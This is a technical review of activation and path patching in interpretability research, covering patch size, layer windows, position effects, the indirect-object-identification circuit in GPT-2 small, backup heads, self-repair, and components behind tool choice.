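| Model and unit | Changed part: tokens | Restoration | Unchanged part: tokens | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, single tokens | 21.8 | 0.783 | 53.2 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 × 3 blocks | 47.0 | 0.912 | 97.6 | 0.420 |
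| InternVL3.5, single tokens | 5.3 | 0.936 | 11.1 | 0.490 |

Patching the changed part recovered about twice as much as patching the unchanged part, with fewer than half as many tokens. Restricting the comparison to charts where the changed part had no more tokens than the unchanged part reduced the gap in Qwen2.5-VL only slightly, from 0.455 to 0.449.

Patching more tokens does not reliably increase recovery. A separate experiment in the study swapped two legend entries and patched the legend's tokens. Switching to blocks roughly doubled the number of patched tokens but increased recovery by only 0.013, because the smaller patch had already recovered almost everything.

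With blocks in Qwen2.5-VL, patching the whole bar recovered 0.950, only 0.038 more than patching the changed part alone. The two parts' separate effects add up to 1.332, so the joint effect is 71% of the sum, and adding the separate effects would overstate what the bar contributes. For layers in GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the joint peak was higher than the summed one.

### Image tokens are larger than the regions

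The study defines regions in pixels but can patch only whole tokens, and it selects every token that touches a region. Qwen2.5-VL divides the image into a 48 × 48 grid of tokens, and InternVL3.5 uses a 16 × 16 grid. In InternVL3.5, the tokens selected for the changed part cover about 2.1% of the image, three times the area of the changed part.

The edge between the two parts of the bar will usually run through a row of tokens, and the selection rule assigns that row to both parts. Patching the "unchanged" part therefore also copies in some of the changed pixels. This may explain much of its effect, and why the effects of patching each part separately add up to more than the effect of patching both together. Larger tokens should extend further across the edge, and patching the unchanged part does restore more as the unit gets larger.

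Another explanation is that attention in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it, may have spread information about the bar's height to tokens lower down. Patching only the tokens that lie entirely inside the unchanged part would help separate the two explanations.

Token size also accounts for most of the difference in recovery between the models. A 3 × 3 block in Qwen2.5-VL covers the same area of the chart as one token in InternVL3.5. Patching the changed part with single tokens recovers 0.153 less in Qwen2.5-VL than in InternVL3.5, but with blocks it recovers only 0.024 less. Someone who compared only single tokens might mistake this effect of token size for evidence that Qwen2.5-VL spreads information about a bar's height over a wider area.

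Patching blocks instead of single tokens does not close the gap between the models for every part of the chart. When the study swapped two category labels and patched them, blocks raised restoration in Qwen2.5-VL only from 0.717 to 0.784, leaving most of the gap to InternVL3.5, which reached 1.000.

### Recovery at different layers

The study next patched the same tokens after each layer of the language model. Patching one region can show differences between layers that patching every position cannot.

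To compare regions, the study recorded the first layer at which average restoration had fallen to half its value at layer 0:

| Region | Qwen2.5-VL, 28 layers | InternVL3.5, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | About layer 16 or 17 | Layer 24 |
| Vertical scale, single tokens | Layer 22 | Layer 23 |
| Vertical scale, 3 × 3 blocks | Layer 23 | Not tested |

In Qwen2.5-VL, restoration from the scale lasts into deeper layers than restoration from the bar, but in InternVL3.5 the two fade at almost the same depth. The study therefore does not claim that models in general measure the bar first and then apply the scale. Restoration from the legend fades earlier in both models. Averaged over all layers, the changed part of the bar keeps 17 to 26 percentage points more of its initial effect than the legend does.

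The number of positions hardly affected these depths. The curves for the three bar regions had similar shapes, although their heights differed by a factor of about two. Switching from single tokens to blocks also left the shapes almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 for the changed part of the bar. So patching too few tokens would underestimate how much information about the bar is present, but still show roughly the depth at which it fades.

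The study also kept the image fixed and changed the category name, the series name or both in the prompt. Restoration from the category name lasted longer. When both names were changed and patched, the curve lay between the two separate curves. The study describes this as non-additive, but it isn't evidence that the names interact. Each curve shows a share of its own total effect, so the combined curve would be a weighted average of the separate ones if the two names contributed independently.

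### Windows of two and four layers

Patching one layer at a time might underestimate how long information remains at a position, so the study also patched windows of two and four adjacent layers. Restoration was generally higher with these windows, but the order of the regions stayed the same. The legend and series name still had their strongest effects in early windows, and the bar and scale still had substantial effects in later ones.

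The study attributes the higher values to recovery accumulating over more replaced states. This may overstate the effect of the extra layers, because the study plots each result at the centre of its window. A four-layer window that starts at layer 10 is plotted at 11.5. If restoration falls with depth, patching layer 10 alone would have a larger effect than patching a single layer at the plotted depth.

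For example, suppose that single-layer restoration falls by 0.10 per layer, and that a window recovers exactly as much as its first layer alone. At the same plotted depth, the four-layer curve would lie 0.15 above the single-layer curve, and the two-layer curve 0.05 above it. Both windowed curves would look stronger even though the extra layers contributed nothing. An experimenter could measure what those layers add by comparing each window with a single patch at its first layer.

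The additional patches can also have a real effect, because they keep the image tokens from taking in corrupted information again while the text tokens read from them.

These windows cover at most 14% of the layers in Qwen2.5-VL and 11% in InternVL3.5, a much smaller share than the ten-layer windows cover in GPT-J. They also replace residual states instead of component outputs, so they do not add up successive MLP outputs. The stable order of the regions is therefore reassuring for narrow windows of states, but it is little evidence about wide windows of MLP outputs.

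### Information that moves to another position

When patching a region restores less of the answer in later layers, the information may have moved to positions outside the patch. The study traced this by swapping two series in the legend and then patching in clean states. Patching the legend restored the answer in early layers, and patching the series name in the prompt restored it in the middle layers.

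To test whether the second effect depends on the first, the study combined two patches:

1. Run the edited chart and restore the clean states of the legend at an early layer.
2. At a later layer, reset the series name in the prompt to its corrupted states.
3. Measure how much of the recovery from the first patch disappears.

| Positions reset | InternVL3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.967 |
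| Series name in the prompt | 0.701 | 0.541 |
| Category name in the prompt | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| Target bar | 0.909 | 0.967 |

Resetting the series name removed 23% of the recovery in InternVL3.5 and 44% in Qwen2.5-VL, while the other resets removed little or nothing. The study chose both layers using 100 queries and measured these effects on 400 others from different charts, so the layer choice should not have inflated the results.

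More than half of the recovery remained in each model. Part of it may have reached the answer through other positions, but the series-name tokens could also have attended to the legend again after the reset, because the legend's restored states were available in later layers. Resetting the series-name tokens in every later layer would prevent this.

The study also patched two regions, each from a different chart. Suppose a bar has a value of 12. In one chart the bar is one 5-unit tick taller, so its value is 17, and in another the axis numbers are doubled, so its value is 24. If the model combined the taller bar with the doubled scale, it would answer 34, which is wrong for both charts.

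Patching both regions made the combined answer the most probable of the four candidates in 99.6% of cases in InternVL3.5 and 90.8% in Qwen2.5-VL. When both patches came from a single chart with both changes, Qwen2.5-VL also reached 99.6%. Qwen2.5-VL is thus somewhat sensitive to whether the patched tokens come from the same run, so a patch over several regions can have a weaker effect just because it mixes tokens from different runs.

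### All positions or a short prefix

In models that generate images, the number of positions patched can determine whether the patch has any visible effect. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as 576 tokens in 24 rows, from top to bottom. It copied states from a run with one prompt, such as "a red car", into a run with another, such as "a blue car", and checked whether the object's colour changed.

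| Attribute | Prompt pairs | All image positions | Short prefix only | All positions, from a run that differs in another attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 24 | 96% | 8% | 21% |
| Size | 22 | 77% | 14% | 45% |
| Material | 23 | 91% | 0% | 17% |

In a smaller test with six colour pairs, the prefix was 11 tokens long, about 2% of the image. An experimenter who patched only those tokens would conclude that the image tokens have almost no control over colour.

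The control in the last column explains part of the 77% for size. Patching in states from a run with the same size but a different attribute still changed the apparent size in 45% of pairs. Huang attributes this to the image classifier, whose size judgments are affected by other changes in appearance.

Patching all image positions changed the colour at each of the six layers tested, and Huang concludes that control depends on the generation step and not on the layer. But this patch replaces nearly everything the later layers read except the prompt, so it would probably work at any layer. Patching a short prefix had almost no effect at any layer, so that result doesn't show whether the layer matters either. Patches of intermediate size would test this better.

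Intermediate patches do show differences between positions. Huang divided the image into six bands of four rows and patched one band at a time:

| Rows | Patched alone: colour changed | Left out of a full patch: fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5% | 5 points |
| 5–8 | 37% | 11 points |
| 9–12 | 32% | 11 points |
| 13–16 | 16% | 13 points |
| 17–20 | 0% | −3 points |
| 21–24 | 0% | 0 points |

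No band was close to necessary, although two of them were enough on their own in about a third of cases. Leaving out one unit at a time can identify two layers that are both required, but it is not very informative when several positions carry the same information.

The best positions also depend on the attribute. Moving a patch of 144 tokens from the top of the image to the middle raised its success rate from 29% to 58% for colour and size, but lowered it from 62% to 52% for the number and arrangement of objects. With only 10 to 12 pairs per attribute, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two changes is 1 to 78 percentage points.

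Position means something different here than in a chart or a written prompt, because the model generates the image tokens during the run. Patching early tokens can change which tokens follow, and those become input for later steps. When Huang patched the colour only at the beginning, the background took on the new colour but the object kept its own.

### A score that favours the middle window

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared patches of different widths in six models, four of them vision-language models. They gave a model a question with a misleading sentence, such as "no cough reported" beside an X-ray that shows pneumonia. They then took states from a run without the conflict and patched them in at the 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens nearest the answer, or across the whole sequence. For each width, they plotted how far patching each layer moved the model back towards its original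 answer.

They judged the curves in two ways. Smoothness is the average jump between adjacent layers, so a lower value means a smoother curve. For robustness, they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the median of the curves for the five limited widths:

$$\text{Robustness}(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\tilde{S}_K(l) - \text{median}_{K'}\,\tilde{S}_{K'}(l)\right|$$

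Here $\tilde{S}_K(l)$ is the rescaled score at layer $l$ when the patch covers $K$ tokens, and $L$ is the number of layers. These are the results for Hulu-Med-4B, a medical vision-language model:

| Tokens patched | Robustness | Average jump between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.929 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.951 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.974 | 0.074 |
| 32 | 0.826 | 0.015 |
| Whole sequence | 0.747 | 0.017 |

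The widest patches gave the smoothest curves but the lowest robustness. Zhu and colleagues conclude that wide patches mix in irrelevant tokens and obscure the local effect. Patches of eight tokens, the width they use in their other experiments, scored highest in all six models.

However, a robust curve can still misidentify the layers that matter, because robustness only measures agreement between window widths. Robustness also tends to be higher for the middle width tested. Suppose the rescaled scores at one layer are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for widths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. The median is 0.4, the score for eight tokens. If scores rise or fall steadily with width at every layer, the eight-token curve is the median curve and has a robustness of 1, regardless of how the model reads the chart. With widths from 4 to 64, the same trend would give 16 tokens the highest robustness.

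The reported values for eight tokens lie between 0.995 and 0.999, so this is probably close to what happened. The result gives little reason to prefer eight tokens over four or sixteen.

The case against the widest patches is stronger, for reasons other than the score. The two prompts can differ in length, and Zhu and colleagues align their tokens by distance from the answer, so a patch far from the answer may replace a word with an unrelated one. A wide patch may also cover the misleading sentence itself. It would then remove the misleading information in early layers, before it reached other positions, and its curve would differ from those of narrow patches for a legitimate reason.

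The smoothness of the curve across layers is no better as a guide to how many positions to patch. A patch that covers almost every position has a similar effect at every layer because of the transformer's structure, so its curve is flat.

### Blocks of two layers and two positions

A patch can also cover several layers and positions at once. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to solve chains of additions and subtractions, such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", without writing intermediate steps. They changed a number in the problem, copied states from the changed run into the original one, and measured how far the right answer's score fell.

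Patching single states had only marginal effects, so Lin and colleagues patched blocks of states spanning two adjacent layers and two adjacent positions. The effects were then clearest at the end of each equation and moved to deeper layers from one equation to the next. They take this as evidence that the model calculates each intermediate result in turn. They report a similar pattern for different window sizes, but avoided larger blocks because these might inflate the localization.

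Most of the added effect of a 2 × 2 block probably comes from patching the second position. In any window of residual states, the lower-layer patch can matter only through later tokens that read from it, because the upper-layer patch overwrites the same positions. Patching only the upper layer at both positions would show how much the lower-layer patch adds.

Overlapping blocks also make the diagonal path in the plot look thicker. Each state away from the edges of the grid belongs to four blocks, so a single decisive state can produce up to four dark cells. The overlap should not account for the path's direction.

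Lin and colleagues did not patch blocks of states in a larger GPT-2 that started from pretrained weights, because patching single states already had a noticeable effect.

When an effect is missing, changing how the input is corrupted can also reveal it, without a larger patching unit. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), Basu and colleagues found no effect in a vision-language model when they corrupted the input with noise and restored windows of ten layers. When they corrupted the input in another way, patching single layers was enough. They might have concluded that no small group of layers was responsible if they had only varied the window size.

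### Opposite effects that cancel across positions

Patching more positions can also hide a component's effect. Many automatic methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that perform a task, give each connection a single score by adding up its effects at every position in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make an important connection look irrelevant.

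Suppose connection A raises the score of the right answer by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another, while connection B raises it by 1 at the first position and does nothing at the second:

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The sum ranks B above A, even though A has the larger effect at both positions, because A's two effects have opposite signs and cancel. Patching A at both positions in one run would not help if the effects add, since the joint effect would also be zero. Only separate patches, or scores that ignore the sign, show that A matters.

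Summing a connection's effects across positions can also exaggerate its importance. A connection with an effect of 1 at each of five positions scores 5, so it outranks one with an effect of 4 at a single position. Taking absolute values does not correct this. The same problem occurs across layers when a layer window adds many weak contributions into a strong peak.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used gradients to estimate each connection's effect and ranked the connections in different ways. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

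| Comparison, top 1% of connections | Share that differed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or absolute sum over positions | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Absolute sum or largest value over positions | 17.5% | 3.6% |

About one in six of the top connections depended on how the method combined token positions. The comparison does not show which ranking is right.

Better evidence comes from tests of complete circuits. Haklay and colleagues disabled every connection outside a circuit and checked how often the model still gave the same answer. Circuits that could include a connection at some positions but not others needed far fewer connections to match the full model. Part of this saving comes from how they count connections. If a connection matters at only one of ten positions, a circuit that ignores position has to include all ten copies.

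Keeping positions separate is difficult when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans that have the same role across prompts, such as the subject, and add up the effects within each span. Opposite effects can still cancel within a span, and the total doesn't show which token matters most. This is a problem for subjects whose last token matters less than an earlier one.

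The choice of spans mattered for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 41. Researchers put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another. A language model that designed the spans without information about GPT-2's computation put all four digits together. The small circuits found with its spans reproduced GPT-2's answers less well, although the larger ones did better. When the language model also received a list of the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's output, it separated the two pairs of digits as the researchers had, and the resulting circuits performed about as well as theirs.

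## Attention heads in indirect object identification

Haklay and colleagues took their prompts about Mary and John from a test case called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and they attributed the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Although a head is a smaller unit than a window of layers, patching heads one at a time still misses many of the 26, including some that take over when others fail.

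### The task and the circuit

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the book. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

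GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both numbers start from 0. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" to the token after it |
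| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect the repetition in a second way |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are disabled |

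To test the circuit, they replaced every attention output outside it with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a book to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no single right answer. The circuit alone still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### What a layer, a head and a connection reveal

Patching all of a layer's residual states gives the total effect whichever layer is patched, so it can't locate these heads. Patching the attention output of one layer is more informative, but layer 10 contains a name mover, a negative name mover and four backup name movers, so the patch would measure only the net result of heads that have opposing effects.

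Patching heads one at a time separates their effects, but each measured effect includes how later components respond to the patch. An S-inhibition head can therefore have a large effect on the answer without copying a name, and a single-head patch does not distinguish it from a name mover.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure one connection at a time, from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the final residual state or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure is as follows:

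1. Run the original prompt and a prompt with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the other prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

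With the final residual state as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They repeated this step backwards to the earliest heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that only path patching can tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A or B as a whole gives the same results in both circuits, but patching the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

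### A sweep over single heads

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the circuit an ordinary single-head sweep would find. They restored each head's output at all positions, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

The sweep used two kinds of corruption. The first changed only the second "John", either replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or adding noise to its embedding. The second changed only the two names in the first clause, either replacing them with unrelated names or adding noise. The table gives the number of name movers detected, out of three. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run.

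| Corruption | Measure | Second subject corrupted | Names in the first clause corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 1 | 3 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 1 | 1 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 1 | 3 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 3 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 3 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 0 | 3 |

When the second subject was corrupted, the sweep found two or three of the four S-inhibition heads but at most one name mover, which was always head 9.9. When the other names were corrupted, it found all three name movers in five of the six settings, but no S-inhibition heads.

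Zhang and Nanda explain that each corruption traces different information. If only the second "John" changes, both names remain in the first clause, and the S-inhibition heads determine which one the name movers copy. Restoring an S-inhibition head can therefore redirect all three name movers, while restoring a name mover mainly changes that head's own contribution. Restoring the value vectors of the S-inhibition heads together recovered 104% of the total effect with token replacement, but only 49% with noise. Large effects from these heads also increase the standard deviation, which makes the name movers harder to detect.

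If "Mary" is not in the corrupted prompt, restoring an S-inhibition head can only direct the name movers to the wrong name. This makes the heads that copied "Mary" in the clean run easier to identify.

The choice of metric also affected the results. With token replacement at the second subject, the probability metric did not detect the negative name mover head 11.10. The probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was only 0.03, and the detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of that probability to be detected.

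Across both corruptions and all measures, the sweeps detected 11 of the circuit's 26 heads and none outside it. One of the 11, head 0.10, appeared to work against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The 15 missing heads include all eight backup name movers. Using a small patching unit therefore does not guarantee finding every head in a circuit.

### When either component is enough and when both are necessary

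Single patches miss components for two opposite reasons. In the toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, component C either needs both A and B (an AND gate) or works with either one (an OR gate). The truth table for the two gates is:

| A | B | C needs both (AND) | C needs either (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
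| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |

If two components act as an AND gate, restoring one of them in a corrupted run doesn't change the output, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting one in a clean run does. The reverse is true of an OR gate, where restoring either component is enough to change the output.

In the indirect object identification circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring a duplicate token head or a previous token head had almost no effect, because these heads matter only when other heads are active too. Corrupting backup name movers in a clean run also had little effect.

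Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked all the heads by the effect of patching them in each direction. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it had three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. The direction of patching therefore matters more when the two prompts are less alike.

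*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed patching in both directions and comparing the results. A connection that matters only when corrupted belongs to an AND gate, and one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate. Connections that matter in both directions contribute additively. The searches in the two directions must be about equally sensitive, or the method will misclassify additive connections as belonging to gates.

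Most automatic methods for finding circuits only corrupt a clean run. Chen and colleagues point out that such a method can still find part of an OR gate if it removes connections one after another. Once it has removed one of two alternative connections, the other becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's answers but contains only one of the two connections. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

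### Backup name movers

To check for additional copies of the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated and found that other heads had taken over. They named eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing ones that had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and did not belong to another class. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two copy both names equally, one copies "John" more, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. The negative name movers also compensated by lowering the right answer's score less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it.

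*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the compensation more closely. On the paper's prompts, ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond to the ablation, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

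These numbers also help explain why Zhang and Nanda's sweep missed the backup heads, although restoration is supposed to work for OR gates. The truth table assumes that A and B both carry the signal in the clean run, but the backup heads contribute only about 0.07 each on average in that run, so restoring one copies in an output that contains little of the right name. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made of it in the intact model. Its role becomes visible only after the experimenter disables the components it replaces.

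### Self-repair in other models

This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, also occurs outside this circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last token with its output from other prompts, then compared the drop in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

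Replacing a layer can also disrupt later layers, so they expected the top answer's logit to drop by at least the layer's direct contribution. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they replaced layer 18. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

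Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout is not necessary. Their results also show that patching a larger unit does not avoid the problem, because replacing a whole attention layer disables any backups within that layer but not those in later layers.

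Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary training text instead of selected prompts. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

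Some of this compensation comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual state by a measure of the state's size. Ablating a head often makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

Normalization does not explain the backup name movers, however. Gong and colleagues repeated their experiment with the normalization factors fixed at their original values, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

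A few MLP neurons in the final layer also contribute to self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. But the important neurons vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. An experimenter who averages over many prompts could therefore miss all of these neurons.

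Rushing and Nanda question whether "backup" is the right description. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing is ablated. They also copy names when given the residual state that the name movers normally read. The name movers and backup name movers may respond to the same signal, with the earlier heads usually copying the name first, so that the later heads don't need to.

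*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a gradual version of this response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt were removed one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and more. Other heads, which normally suppress the copied answer much as the negative name movers do, gradually stopped suppressing it.

The study then left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct input to the backup heads. The backups hardly responded, and some became slightly less helpful on average. Patching single connections would therefore have missed the compensation that appears when the retrieval heads are ablated completely. The backups may respond to changes that reach them through other components.

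### Groups of heads and the cost of finding them

Patching several components together can reveal effects that patching them one at a time does not. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that ablating any one MLP after the first layer left performance on indirect object identification largely intact, but ablating all of them made the model fail. This could mean that the MLPs compensate for one another or that each contributes a little.

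They also patched all four S-inhibition heads together, because the heads within a class can influence one another. The patched outputs came from prompts with changed names or word order, which separated two signals: which name appears twice, and where it first appears. Reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing the name signal alone lowered it to 1.77. (Other researchers later tried to isolate the position signal with a subspace patch.)

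Patching a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on prompts containing three unrelated names, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. The other 118 heads must therefore lower the logit difference, on balance, when the circuit is disabled.

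In these experiments, the researchers already knew which heads to group. Without that knowledge, the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable:

| Heads in the group | Number of groups among 144 heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| 11 | About 9 quadrillion |

Testing every triple of heads on 500 prompts would take almost 244 million runs of the model. In a model with 1,024 heads, testing every triple on just one prompt would take more than 178 million runs.

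Even a complete search of triples might not reveal the backups in GPT-2 small. Ablating the one triple made up of the three name movers lowers the logit difference by just 5%, so it might not stand out. Seeing the full joint effect requires ablating the eight backups as well, for a group of eleven heads.

A small set of heads can be tested exhaustively. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads from the circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations of active and masked heads. For each head, they compared how much it helped on its own with how much it helped in the least and most favourable combinations. They call a head redundant to the extent that other heads can reduce its usefulness, and synergistic to the extent that other heads can increase it.

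A similar test on pairs of heads distinguished redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs. Name mover head 9.6 made the prediction worse in its least favourable combination but improved it in others. Extending the test to all 144 heads would require about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by starting with a group the experimenter already knows. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating the known group, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. If $E_u$ is the effect of ablating head $u$ alone and $E_{u \mid S}$ is its additional effect after ablating group $S$, then

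$$E_{u \mid S} - E_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

Here $I$ stands for the same interaction terms that make a joint effect differ from a sum of single effects. With the three name movers as $S$, the sum of interactions has seven terms for each remaining head: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads. The method measures their total without testing each combination. It needs 284 measurements per prompt to cover the 141 remaining heads.

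In this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, where chance is 50%. Ablating other groups of three heads gave only 40%, even though it did similar damage, so the result depends on starting with the right group. In tests on four kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with directly measured self-repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

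Wang and colleagues used a different shortcut to look for components missing from their circuit. They ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then compared the remaining logit differences. A large gap would mean that the full model has components outside the circuit that compensate for the ablated heads. The gap was small for random groups and whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when they built groups by repeatedly adding the head that most increased it. These groups mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation. The 26 heads, including the backups, therefore do not account for everything the model can use to choose the name.

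## Heads and whole sublayers in tool choice and number comparison

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads. Heads are hard to compare with MLPs because a layer has only one MLP but may have 8 or 32 heads. Their ranking can depend on whether the experimenter adds up the effects, averages them or uses only the strongest component.

### Attention and MLPs in tool choice

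Language models that act as agents often choose from a list of tools, such as functions that check the weather or search the web. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind this choice. They ran a request that calls for one tool, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?", and replaced one component's output with its output from a request that calls for another tool. They measured the effect as the change in the model's score for the first tool. They patched every head and every MLP layer, and averaged the effects over ten pairs of tools.

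| | Gemma 3 4B: heads | Gemma 3 4B: MLPs | Qwen 3 4B: heads | Qwen 3 4B: MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 272 | 34 | 1,152 | 36 |
| Sum of all effects | 73.3 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| Average effect | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.022 | 0.094 |
| Strongest component | 6.48 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Three strongest, summed | 12.6 | 4.7 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Five strongest, summed | 16.1 | 6.8 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

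Attention heads account for 80% of the summed effect in Gemma and 88% in Qwen. But the average MLP has 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. Gemma's strongest head has three times the effect of its strongest MLP, while in Qwen the two are almost equal.

The first two results are compatible because Gemma has 8 heads for every MLP and Qwen has 32. Attention's total effect is therefore about 4.1 times that of the MLPs in Gemma (8 / 1.94) and 7.6 times in Qwen (32 / 4.19). If every component had the same effect, attention would account for 89% of the total in Gemma and 97% in Qwen, which is more than its measured share in both models.

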